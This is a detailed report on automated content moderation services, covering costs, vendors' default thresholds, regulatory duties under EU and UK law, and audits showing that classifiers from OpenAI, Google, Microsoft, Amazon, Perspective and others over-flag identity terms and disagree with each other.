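The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, TechInformed reports, so a club could run it on a good gaming computer. It has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion at a time, according to *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, its page in Microsoft's model catalogue. Since the model is in that catalogue, a developer who doesn't want to run it can rent it from a cloud vendor and still supply the policy.

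Time may be a bigger constraint than money. Microsoft's built-in filter adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds per check, so 100,000 checks run one after another take under three hours. If a reasoning model took two seconds per post (an invented figure), the same number would take about 56 hours. Running several copies shortens the wait but needs more hardware. In some recent launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. Among the general-purpose models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the cheapest to run and came fairly close to GPT-5.5 on a more lenient score.

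OpenAI saves time by using small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model sees. A forum could do the same with OpenAI's free moderation endpoint. But the forum's written policy would then apply only to posts the endpoint had flagged as suspicious. If the endpoint missed a coded insult, a rule against that insult would have no effect.

### Copied policies

A more basic objection is that most developers may paste in the vendor's sample policy. OpenAI published a set of these policies in March 2026, covering risks to teenagers such as harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) observes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. That difficulty is a good reason to publish samples, but also to expect developers to use them unchanged. Applications that used the same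 policy with the same model would share a definition of harm as fully as if they all used one hosted service.

Developers may also rarely save old versions of their policies. If a forum edits its rules in April without saving the old text, it can't explain in June why it removed a post in March, or check whether the edit helped. Amazon lets customers save numbered versions of a guardrail, as AWS explains, but developers who paste a policy into an application's code have to save the old versions themselves.

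One argument that developers remain in charge is that they can read a copied policy and delete any sentence they disagree with. If they publish the text, users can argue about it too. OpenAI calls its sample policies a starting point and urges developers to adapt them, because developers know their own products best. Some copying may also be desirable. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that advised on the policies, hopes they will set "a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem", which would leave each site free to add rules.

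This reply shows that developers can easily undo the copying, which they can't do with a vendor's trained classifier. It doesn't show whether they actually do. Different policies also don't guarantee different mistakes, because a model that overlooks who is speaking will do so under any policy.

### Sharing the responsibility

In their study of Perspective API, Rieder and Skop proposed cooperative responsibility, in which Jigsaw and the sites that used its scores would share the task of moderating well. They didn't place the blame on the vendor or the site alone. Jigsaw controlled the definition of toxicity, while a newspaper controlled what happened to a comment with a high score.

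If a newspaper automatically deletes comments in a dialect that Perspective misreads, both the newspaper and Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, have contributed to the mistake. The newspaper could have tested the threshold on its own readers' comments, and Jigsaw was better placed to discover that the error affected dialect speakers everywhere. To cooperate, Jigsaw would have to report known weaknesses, and newspapers would have to report moderation mistakes to Jigsaw. Hartmann and colleagues ask for part of this, recommending that vendors give better guidance on thresholds and be more open about limitations.

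The idea describes moderation more accurately than the vendors' terms do, but nothing enforces it. A vendor whose contract makes the customer responsible for every failure has little reason to look for failures on the customer's site, and a small forum can't make Google investigate one.

### What the law requires of the operator

European law also places most of the responsibility on the application's operator. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, doesn't require a forum to scan everything its members write. But if a forum, even a small one, removes a post as illegal or against its rules, Article 17 generally requires it to tell the author why, including whether software detected the post or made the decision.

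Larger operators have further duties. Under Article 15, they must publish an annual report with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated moderation. Under Article 20, platforms must let users appeal and can't decide appeals by software alone. Small businesses, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, are exempt from both. OpenAI's published figures don't show how often its flag is wrong, so an operator that uses the flag would have to measure the error rate on its own posts.

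The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to services where users can encounter other users' posts, with no general exemption for small sites. The operator must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it. If it uses software to find such content, its terms of service must explain this, and users must be able to complain when the software takes down a post in a way the terms don't allow. Breaches can cost an operator up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The EU's maximum fine is 6% of worldwide revenue.

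Newspaper comment sections, which Perspective was partly built to serve, have lighter duties under both laws. The UK act exempts services where users can only comment on the operator's own content. The EU act doesn't treat a comment section as an online platform if it is a minor addition to the newspaper, although the duty to give reasons probably still applies.

### Whether the law reaches the vendor

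The UK act defines the provider of a regulated service as whoever controls who can use it, so selling a classifier doesn't make a vendor a provider. The regulator, Ofcom, can still demand information from anyone who appears to hold what it needs. If it orders an expert report on a forum, companies that supply relevant services to the forum must help the expert. Ofcom can also order a service to use accredited technology against terrorist or child abuse material, and accreditation requires a minimum level of accuracy. Neither the UK act nor the EU act sets such a minimum for ordinary classifiers of hate or harassment.

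Hartmann and colleagues complain of "a concerning absence of public scrutiny" of commercial moderation services. A related legal complaint is that the EU act's duties on audits and data access don't apply to these services, even when thousands of sites rely on them.

The text of the act largely supports this. Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, and Article 40 gives regulators and approved researchers access to data, but both apply only to designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A classifier that receives a post and returns a score doesn't store the post for a user or show it to the public, so it almost certainly isn't a platform, however many posts it checks. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run designated services, such as YouTube, Bing and Amazon's store, but the audits of those services don't cover the classifiers the companies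 sell to others.

EU regulators have some ability to scrutinize a hosted classifier, so the argument goes too far if it means they have none. A designated platform that rents one must include it when assessing the risks of its moderation systems, and the auditor can examine how the platform uses it. Regulators can ask the platform to explain how the system works and how it was tested. In an investigation, the Commission can also request information from other businesses that may know about a suspected breach, possibly including the vendor. Researchers have less power, because Article 40 lets a platform ask for a change to their request if it doesn't have the data, and a platform that rents a classifier is unlikely to have the vendor's training posts.

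None of this helps the members of a cycling forum. The forum is far too small for an audit, and its vendor isn't a platform. If the filter misclassifies posts because of the way some members write, the forum owes them an explanation, but it may have only a score to explain the decision.

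## How widely vendor settings are adopted and how often they are changed

Vendors call their default settings starting points, while critics worry that many developers never change them. Nobody has counted how many developers keep the defaults. When Hartmann and colleagues selected five services for their 2025 audit, they found "no systematic research on the usage frequency" of commercial moderation services, so they chose ones that came up repeatedly. Later studies have filled only small parts of that gap.

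Customer counts show how many developers use a moderation service, but not how many keep its default settings. A newspaper can send every comment to OpenAI's endpoint, ignore the flag it returns and apply thresholds its editors have tested, while a cycling forum can run Microsoft's default filter without knowing that it exists.

### What platforms told the UK regulator's consultants

Some of the best evidence on use comes from interviews that Ofcom commissioned the consultancy Winder.AI to conduct with platforms of various sizes, moderation vendors and industry experts. Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023) reported in *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* that most large platforms used outside tools at some level, even if they had strong engineering teams. Smaller platforms were less likely to build their own models and often relied on other companies. The consultants combined and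 anonymised the answers, so "most" can't be turned into a percentage.

Price probably explains a lot of this. Basic filtering from the big cloud vendors cost about a dollar per 1,000 messages, while a small in-house team could easily cost more than a million dollars. At those prices, a site would have to check about a billion messages before the vendor's fees matched the cost of the team.

The interviews also suggest that many customers don't use vendors' models as supplied. Nearly all the vendors adapted their models to each client. Platforms that had adopted an outside tool overwhelmingly said they had underestimated the time and effort needed to get satisfactory results. One had been working with its vendor for over a year because it was hard to train the models on data that resembled the platform's own.

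But these customers could afford the work. Some vendors charged five or six figures a year for a package, and large clients paid six or seven. A forum that pays a dollar per 1,000 messages is unlikely to get a consultant at that price. Winder and colleagues sensibly concluded that small competitors can't just buy a tool and forget about it, but nothing prevents a small site from doing so.

### What developers write in their code

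Public code shows developers' settings more directly. *How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (Zine, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,398 GitHub repositories that run language models through OpenAI's Python library or one of two popular open-source tools. Software recorded every option that developers had explicitly set in each project's code.

Developers left most options alone. Across the three tools, 78.9% of available options appeared in at most 10% of the repositories that used the tool. In the median repository, a call to OpenAI set four options. The most common combination specified only the model and the message, left everything else at its default, and appeared in about 27% of the repositories that set more than one OpenAI option.

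Many options matter to only a few projects, so most developers have no reason to change them. These figures therefore don't mean that four out of five developers keep the defaults. The count also includes developers who changed nothing and only wrote out the default value.

The study also covers little of moderation. Its category for safety options includes asking OpenAI for moderation scores, and every OpenAI option appeared in at least one repository. But it didn't cover the separate endpoint where developers send content to be checked. Many of Microsoft's and Amazon's customers can also set thresholds in a web console, and a search of code would tend to miss those.

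### Perspective's 500 million requests a day

Perspective is the best-documented case. By 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day. The New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb all used it. The request count doesn't show how many sites were sending requests, and it can't show how many accepted a default threshold, because Perspective returned only scores.

In their 2026 review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues discuss why it spread. It appeared when platforms needed a way to check posts in bulk. In 2017, after several high-profile harassment campaigns, Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Perspective cost nothing, responded in about a tenth of a second, and offered larger quotas on request. Developers could send it a sentence and get back a single number that seemed easy to interpret. It also had better documentation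 than most commercial services.

Perspective gained credibility from Google's name and from the New York Times' decision to adopt a moderation tool built with Jigsaw. The review argues that this credibility led people to trust Perspective before anyone had properly validated it. Accuracy also played some part, since Tonneau and colleagues found that Perspective did better on real posts than the academic models.

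Researchers also used Perspective because other researchers did. To compare a new language model with older ones, they needed the same measure of toxicity, even if a better one was available. Each new study that used Perspective gave later researchers more reason to use it too. Newspapers have much less need for scores that match other people's, so this explains Perspective's dominance in research better than its use in comment sections. The review draws on published work and didn't survey the sites that used the service.

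### How the score reached people who never used Perspective

Of the 241 papers, 18 were broad critiques. The table shows how the other 223 used Perspective.

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing Perspective as a detector of toxicity or hate speech | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering text used to train language models | 29 |

Researchers used Perspective as a measuring tool in 140 of these papers (63%), so any mistakes it made could affect their findings. The 90 papers on training and evaluating language models matter most, because those models reach people who may never have visited a site that used Perspective.

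In the Tech Brew interview *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to help evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. She described one test, RealToxicityPrompts, as the standard way to evaluate toxicity in language models. The tester gives a model half-sentences designed to elicit toxic text, collects the completions, and sends them to Perspective for scoring.

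A company filters training data by scoring the text with Perspective and removing whatever scores too high. Vasserman warned that this is easy to overdo. People often abuse others for their identity, so removing toxic text can also remove a lot of ordinary discussion of that identity. The model may then treat words like "gay" or "Muslim" as toxic.

Using one tool for both jobs can hide its mistakes. Perspective tends to give African-American English scores that are too high, which could affect a language model in three stages:

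1. A company removes high-scoring text from its training data. Harmless posts in the dialect disappear with the abuse, so the model learns less about how its speakers write.
2. Researchers use Perspective's scores as labels to train a method that steers the model away from toxic text. The method learns to steer it away from the dialect too.
3. Perspective grades the model. Avoiding the dialect improves the grade, so the earlier mistakes look like progress.

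Having people label a sample of the model's output could reveal the problem, especially if some of them speak the dialect. Hartmann and colleagues give examples of researchers using Perspective in each of these ways, including to grade models trained on Perspective's own labels. They acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative, so they can't say how much it amplified the errors.

### How 0.7 came to mean toxic

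To report how often a model produces toxic text, researchers have to decide which Perspective scores count as toxic. Many used a cut-off such as 0.7, often without reporting it, so "toxic" in their studies meant in practice whatever Perspective scored at or above that cut-off.

The scores can overstate how likely a comment is to be toxic, because Jigsaw adjusted them using a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose seven in ten comments scoring 0.7 in such a dataset are toxic. On a forum where only 1% of comments are toxic, toxic comments are 50 times rarer than in the dataset and acceptable ones are nearly twice as common. For every seven toxic and three acceptable comments with that score in the dataset, an equally large sample from the forum would have 0.14 toxic and 5.94 acceptable ones. Only about 2% of the forum's comments scoring 0.7 would be toxic, assuming its toxic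 and acceptable comments otherwise resembled those in the dataset.

Under Jigsaw's definition, a rude comment was toxic only if it was also likely to make people leave, but the people who labelled the training comments were told that either one was enough. A developer who read the definition and adopted the score was therefore using a broader idea of toxicity than the definition described.

Not everyone who used the score applied the same cut-off. Coral's default for news sites was 0.8, so researchers could count a comment scoring 0.75 as toxic while a news site published it without a warning.

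### Microsoft's classifier inside other companies' products

Coral chose that threshold for its own customers, and companies that build Microsoft's classifier into their products do the same. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, added a guardrail for harmful content in May 2026, according to its *Agents release notes* (2026). The guardrail uses Azure AI Content Safety, and customers who turn it on in an AI agent's settings get Microsoft's four harm categories through UiPath's product.

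Microsoft groups the eight levels of its text scale in pairs: 0 and 1 are safe, 2 and 3 low, 4 and 5 medium, and 6 and 7 high. The default setting for its language models is medium, and therefore a threshold of 4. Several companies that use the classifier start with a different threshold.

WSO2, which makes software for managing traffic between applications, provides different starting thresholds in different products. WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation*, the guide for its AI Workspace, lists thresholds of 4 for hate and violence, 5 for sexual content and 3 for self-harm. These apply by default once a developer adds the guardrail. The hate and violence thresholds match Microsoft's, but the sexual content threshold is looser.

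WSO2's self-harm threshold is stricter than Microsoft's, which matters for the bereavement forum. If the classifier follows Microsoft's written examples, Microsoft's default allows the level 3 example, in which a bereaved person with thoughts of self-harm asks for advice, but WSO2's blocks it.

In WSO2's AI Gateway, the Azure Content Safety guardrail sets the threshold for every category to −1, or off, by default. According to WSO2's *Azure Content Safety*, only categories with a threshold of 0 or higher go to Microsoft for analysis. A developer who adds the guardrail without setting any thresholds therefore gets no checks for harmful content from it.

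The same WSO2 guide recommends thresholds of 1 or 2 for family-friendly applications. In a children's encyclopedia, a threshold of 1 could block the sentence "Carnivores such as lions and tigers are prone to killing one another," which Microsoft gives as an example of level 1 violence. The guide also calls level 3 medium, while Microsoft counts it as low, so developers who follow WSO2's labels may end up with a stricter filter than they intended.

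For a third product, WSO2's API Manager, the guide *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation Guardrail* shows a threshold of 2 in every category. It labels these values as an example for an assistant that helps with newsletters, so they aren't defaults, but developers may still copy them.

MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting applications, uses a default threshold of 2. Its *Azure Content Safety Policy* recommends this setting, which blocks content of low severity and above. Its *A2A v1 Azure Content Guardrails Policy* gives the same default for messages between AI agents. Both guides describe 0 as stricter because it blocks anything above 0. But MuleSoft uses a shortened scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, with nothing between 0 and 2, so the two settings as described block the same content.

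Two tools for developers also list different defaults, but in practice both flag content from level 2 upwards. Mozilla.ai's *Azure Content Safety*, a guide to software that gives various classifiers a common interface, lists a default of 2. LangWatch's *Azure Content Safety*, which covers a service that tests and monitors AI applications, lists 1. LangWatch also uses the shortened scale by default, which turns level 1 into 0.

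The table shows what would happen to the cyclist's post about slapping drivers, at violence level 3, and to Microsoft's example of a bereaved person asking for advice.

| Product | Default threshold | "Need to be slapped" | Bereaved person asking for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's filter for text models | 4 in every category | Allowed | Allowed |
| WSO2 AI Workspace | Hate 4, sexual 5, self-harm 3, violence 4 | Allowed | Blocked |
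| WSO2 AI Gateway | Off in every category | Allowed | Allowed |
| MuleSoft | 2 in every category | Blocked | Blocked |
| Mozilla.ai | 2 in every category | Flagged | Flagged |
| LangWatch | 1 in every category | Flagged | Flagged |

Other settings can matter as much as the threshold. With Mozilla.ai's software, a developer can average the severity across the four categories instead of using the highest. A bomb threat with a severity of 7 for violence and 0 for the other three then averages 1.75, which is below the threshold of 2, so it passes.

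Unlike Microsoft's built-in filter, WSO2 and MuleSoft reject the request by default if they can't reach the classifier. MuleSoft's policy for language models doesn't check streamed answers, whatever the threshold.

An application can therefore differ from Microsoft's default without its developer making any decision, because a developer who keeps MuleSoft's default accepts MuleSoft's judgement instead of Microsoft's. A survey that recorded only whether developers had kept "the default" would group this application with those that use Microsoft's own setting, even though only this application blocks the slapping post.

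These differences weaken the idea that every product that adopts the classifier also adopts the same threshold. But the harm categories and scores still come from Microsoft, so a mistake in a score affects every product in the table that checks that category.

### Developers who change their settings

Some developers do change the settings, as Bell's startup did when it set its filters to block only high-severity content. In February 2026, jaehyung1.lee, a developer at LG Electronics, was worried that sensitive prompts were getting past a filter set to the high threshold, the loosest setting open to most of Microsoft's customers. A Microsoft moderator tested the prompts and shared a setting that blocked them.

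Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, describes trying to adjust the filters for software that transcribes the notes of psychologists and psychiatrists. These notes routinely mention self-harm because assessing it is part of the job. Müller's team customised the filters and asked Microsoft for an exception for self-harm, but the service kept blocking the notes. It would be wrong to count this team as having accepted the vendor's judgement.

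Other developers want to choose a threshold but don't know how. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked about an image the service had flagged for violence with a score of only 0.35. The developer wanted to publish harmless pictures of things like skulls and weapons, and wondered whether to ignore flags with scores below 0.5. Another user replied that OpenAI doesn't publish the scores at which it flags content, and suggested that OpenAI return the cut-off with each result.

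The developer also considered zero tolerance for harassment and sexual content involving minors. Such thresholds would have had no effect on images, however carefully they were chosen, because OpenAI checks those categories only in text.

Moving between vendors raises a similar problem. Jimstacy2 (2024) had tested a product with OpenAI's scores and was about to launch it on Azure. In *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, the developer asked how those scores corresponded to Microsoft's low, medium and high levels. The scores and levels don't correspond, because OpenAI's scores measure confidence and Microsoft's levels measure severity. The developer would have to run the same content through both services and use the results to choose new settings.

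Forum posts can't show how many developers adopt vendor settings or how often they change them, because people mostly post when something goes wrong. Developers are also more likely to notice a filter that blocks too much, which produces errors and customer complaints, than one that lets abuse through, which may give no sign of it. Support forums therefore probably make it look as if developers loosen their filters more often than they tighten them.

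### When keeping a default makes sense

Research on other kinds of software shows that keeping a default can be reasonable. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren, 2020) used 59 datasets to test whether models performed more than slightly worse when a setting that developers choose before training was left at its default instead of tuned. For some settings they didn't, and in some cases the default performed better than a value found by a short search.

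That result applies only partly to moderation. The researchers could judge those defaults by measuring how well the model predicted on each dataset. No single measure like that can determine the right moderation threshold for every site, because sites differ in how much each kind of mistake harms them. Most small sites also have no labelled posts for comparing settings.

Hartmann and colleagues found in a 2025 audit that moderation services were often better at ranking hateful posts above acceptable ones than at separating the two with a cut-off. This suggests that the thresholds caused some of the errors.

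Defaults can also be acceptable without being very good. *Rethinking Default Values* (Mantovani, 2020) notes that machine-learning defaults usually give acceptable results, but that different tools can suggest different defaults for the same algorithm. In a large experiment, a new set of optimised defaults did better than those in popular tools. WSO2 and MuleSoft suggest different thresholds for the same classifier, and their guides don't report tests showing which works better.

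The people who set defaults may not be sure of them. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (2021) examined 81 changes to default values in cloud software. For 10 of 32 numeric settings, developers had adjusted the old default to fix a failure in live use, usually without much confidence in the new number. Developers later changed one of these defaults three more times. Moderation vendors may be more careful, but customers can't tell from the number alone how much testing the vendor did.

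None of these studies measured how strongly a default influences what people choose. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) is more relevant, though it concerns tools that let social media users filter what they see. It predicts that some users will keep the defaults because they don't want to spend time on settings, and others because they lack the skills to change them. Software developers have more of these skills, but those at a two-person startup may be just as short of time.

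Zine and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,000 machine-learning repositories in which developers often relied on default values. Many developers probably keep moderation defaults too, but the analysis gives no basis for estimating how many.

A vendor could test the effect of its default settings with a fairly simple experiment. It could give half its new customers a low threshold and half a medium one, tell them all how to change it, and look at their settings six months later. If most customers in each group had kept their starting threshold, the vendor's choice would largely determine what those applications block. If the two groups had ended up with similar settings, the developers would be deciding for themselves.

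### Records that could answer the question

Some vendors could work out much of how widely their settings are used and how often they are changed from records they probably already have. Microsoft applies its customers' thresholds on its own servers, so it should be able to count how many customers use the default guardrail and how many have made it stricter or looser. Customers need approval to turn the harm filters off, so Microsoft should also know how many have applied and how many it has refused. Amazon could count how many Bedrock customers use a guardrail and how many keep the console's preset strengths.

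Vendors would need to report both the share of customers who keep the default and the share of requests it applies to. In an invented example, a service has 950 small customers who each send 1,000 requests a day and 50 large ones who each send a million. If every small customer keeps the default and every large one changes it, 95% of customers use the default, but it applies to less than 2% of requests. Critics could cite the first figure and vendors the second. The interviews for Ofcom suggest that real customers may split roughly this way, with large ones doing most of the customising.

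Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default in newer Gemini models. It could check how many developers who had chosen a threshold for an older model set one again when they moved to a newer one. It would also have to ask those who left the filters off why they did so, because some may have agreed that the new models were safe enough.

OpenAI's records would be less useful, because OpenAI can't tell whether an application follows the endpoint's flag, applies its own threshold or ignores the result. Public code could help, since researchers could find projects that call the endpoint and check whether the next few lines read the flag or compare a score with a number. The data and analysis software that Zine and colleagues have released would be a good place to start.

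## Whether different services make the same mistakes

If a forum wrongly blocks a post, another forum might accept it, but only if the two forums' moderation services make different mistakes. Services with the same bias can still reach different decisions about a particular post, so two large tests can both be right even though their findings seem to conflict. Hartmann and colleagues found in their 2025 audit that five commercial services all tended to treat the names of minority groups as signs of hate. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems the same sentences and got very different scores.

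### Five services and the same texts

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective, Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They ran the main tests twice, in spring and summer, and got consistent results. Three of the researchers had already audited four services in *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024). They reported that vendors seemed to have mostly removed biases concerning women, but not those concerning LGBTQ+ people and people of colour.

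The test texts came from four public collections of texts labeled as hateful or not. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse. SBIC and ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes, irony or hints instead of slurs. ToxiGen includes, for example, the claim that people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin. A language model wrote much of ToxiGen.

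Each service has its own categories, so the team chose the ones that best matched each collection and used the highest score among them. The table shows the results for one implicit and one explicit collection.

| Service | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: acceptable texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: acceptable texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
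| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 76.8% |
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 61.2% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 42.3% |

The 33.2% miss rate reported for OpenAI is probably a misprint. The audit also reports that OpenAI was 70.3% accurate on ToxiGen, where half the texts were hateful. Since OpenAI wrongly flagged 5.6% of the acceptable texts, that accuracy implies it missed about 54% of the hateful ones. Its F1 score implies the same miss rate, and the figures for each of the other four services are internally consistent.

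All five services missed more hate in ToxiGen than in HateXplain and wrongly flagged more acceptable texts in HateXplain. But a site's choice of vendor still mattered a great deal. Given 1,000 hateful and 1,000 acceptable ToxiGen texts, Google's service would flag 645 of the hateful ones and 391 of the acceptable ones, while Perspective would flag only 246 and 12.

Much of that gap comes from where the thresholds were set. Hartmann and colleagues also measured how often a hateful text scored higher than an acceptable one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On ToxiGen, that happened 82.9% of the time with Perspective and 65.0% with Google, where guessing would give 50%. So Perspective was much better at telling hateful texts from acceptable ones, even though it missed twice as many hateful ones. It would have caught more of them with a lower threshold.

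Microsoft's poor results have a simpler explanation, which is that the Azure Content Moderator categories the team used covered offensive language, profanity and two kinds of sexual content, with none specifically for hate. Microsoft's newer service, Azure AI Content Safety, does have a hate category. OpenAI has also replaced the audited classifier, releasing a GPT-4o-based successor about a month after the tests ended. The table is therefore a poor guide to either vendor today, and later tests, such as *Aetheria* (2025), use the newer services. Google's audited model dates from August 2023. Amazon gave no model version or date, so customers can't easily tell whether an old test still applies.

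### Swapping one word for another

The services also did better for some groups than for others, but the pattern depended on the collection. OpenAI's service ranked texts about LGBTQ+ people less accurately than texts about any other group in Civil Comments, but more accurately than texts about any other group in HateXplain. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were acceptable.

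Comparisons like these can mislead, because the texts about one group may be harder to judge. In their next experiment, Hartmann and colleagues therefore changed only the word for the group. For example, they compared the scores for "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". They used 34 such word pairs in about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and in another 9,190 sentence pairs based on HateXplain.

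Words for LGBTQ+ people raised the score with every service and in both sets of sentences. The word "gay" had an especially large effect, adding 0.24 on average. That increase would take a comment from 0.60 to 0.84, past the default threshold of 0.8 in Coral's plugin.

The effect was smaller or absent for some other groups. Averaged across the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, but "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, below the 0.33 for "Being White is fun". Words for Latino people also tended to lower the score. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few hateful examples about these groups, which would also explain why the services often missed hate against them.

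The vendors differed here too. Amazon's service had the strongest bias against words for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's had the least bias overall.

### Tracing a score to single words

For the last experiment, the team used a method called SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a score. It hides words in different combinations and measures how the score changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service scores the phrase "gay wedding" at 0.55. The score is 0.45 with "wedding" hidden, and 0.05 with either "gay" or both words hidden. Revealing "gay" adds 0.40 if "wedding" is hidden and 0.50 if it isn't, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. Revealing "wedding" adds nothing if "gay" is hidden and 0.10 if it isn't, so it contributes 0.05. The two contributions add up to 0.50, which is how much the score rises when both words are revealed.

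The number of combinations grows quickly with the length of a text, so Hartmann and colleagues analysed only texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain that a service had misjudged. They still needed more than a million queries. For Perspective and Microsoft, that meant two weeks of continuous requests.

Words such as "gay", "jews" and "hindu" were among the main causes of wrong flags across the services. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's wrong flags on ToxiGen, 26 named a group. When a service missed hate, cheerful words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" often contributed most, so hateful texts that sound pleasant could go unflagged. The team looked only at errors, so these results don't show how often the same words contributed to correct decisions.

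Two of the researchers also read a sample of 2,014 misjudged texts and sorted them by type of mistake. The table shows three types, as a share of each service's wrong flags or misses in the sample.

| Type of mistake | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags: neutral mention of a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Wrong flags: slur or swear word used without hate | 16% | 13% | 5% | 16% | 23% |
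| Misses: implicit hate | 23% | 19% | 24% | 28% | 24% |

Implicit hate was a similar problem for all five services, but the causes of wrong flags varied more. Perspective seldom flagged a text just for naming a group, but it often reacted to slurs. The other four services all flagged two harmless descriptive sentences in the audit as hate.

### Seven systems that disagreed

Fasching and Lelkes assembled their sentences from parts. Each hateful sentence starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and adds one of about 55 hateful phrases. Most also end with one of 70 incitements, which range from mild hostility to specific calls for harm. Combining the parts in every possible way produced 958,500 hateful sentences, or 7,668 for each group. The researchers added nearly 380,000 positive and neutral sentences, for a total of about 1.3 million.

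Three of the seven systems were hosted moderation services: OpenAI's newer endpoint, Perspective and an endpoint from the French company Mistral. The other four were general-purpose language models that the researchers asked to rate each sentence: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large, all of which are now old.

Mistral's endpoint gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.943, while Perspective gave them 0.514. The systems gave higher and more consistent scores to hate based on sexual orientation, race and gender, with averages between 0.77 and 0.82. Scores averaged 0.56 for hate based on education level and 0.50 for hate against interest groups, such as animal rights activists. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

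The table gives the average scores for hateful sentences about two of the groups.

| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 |

OpenAI's endpoint gave the second-highest score for Christians but the lowest for woke people. This may be because its hate category covers only protected groups, which include religions but not political attitudes. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as hate, and a low score for insults against woke people isn't necessarily a mistake.

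The scores also exaggerate the disagreement because different systems' scores measure different things. A score of 0.5 from one system can lead to the same decision as 0.9 from another if their thresholds differ enough.

Fasching and Lelkes therefore looked at which sentences each system flagged, except for Perspective, which returns only scores. They inferred from the results that Mistral's endpoint flagged text scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flagged text scoring above about 0.40. The estimate for OpenAI may apply only to hate, since the developer who asked about pictures of skulls and weapons had an image flagged for violence with a score of 0.35.

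The general-purpose models had no fixed score above which they flagged a sentence. GPT-4o and Claude flagged nearly every sentence containing certain slurs, even when they gave the sentence a low score. Mistral Large flagged sentences about Christians at lower scores than sentences containing a slur for Black people.

The widest disagreements involved positive sentences about groups identified by a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people." When the slur was one for Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's endpoint from 0.018 to 0.142. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count high scores for such sentences as false positives, but many forums would want to remove praise for the Klan.

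Real abuse varies more than these templates and often depends on context, slang or coded language. The study also covered only English, and the researchers had not yet compared the systems' scores with people's judgements. They have since started to do so, according to *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, a summary from their university's Annenberg School for Communication.

### How a shared bias leads to different decisions

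Suppose a forum member writes, "My gay neighbour parks like an idiot." Without the word "gay", two services would both score the sentence at 0.25. Both have the bias that Hartmann and colleagues measured, so the word raises the score by 0.24, to 0.49. The service that flags text above 0.40 blocks the post, while the one that flags text above 0.629 allows it. If the sentence had started at 0.45, the word would have raised it to 0.69, and both services would have blocked it.

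The bias is the same in both cases, but whether it causes the same mistake depends on the rest of the sentence and on the thresholds. Both forums would wrongly block extra posts by gay users, though often different posts.

Moderation services don't give identical scores. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of how removing toxic posts distorts debate, compared Perspective's scores for tweets with the highest score OpenAI's endpoint gave each one, and found a correlation of 0.72. This means the two sets of scores shared only about half their variation, so the services could often lead to different decisions about borderline posts.

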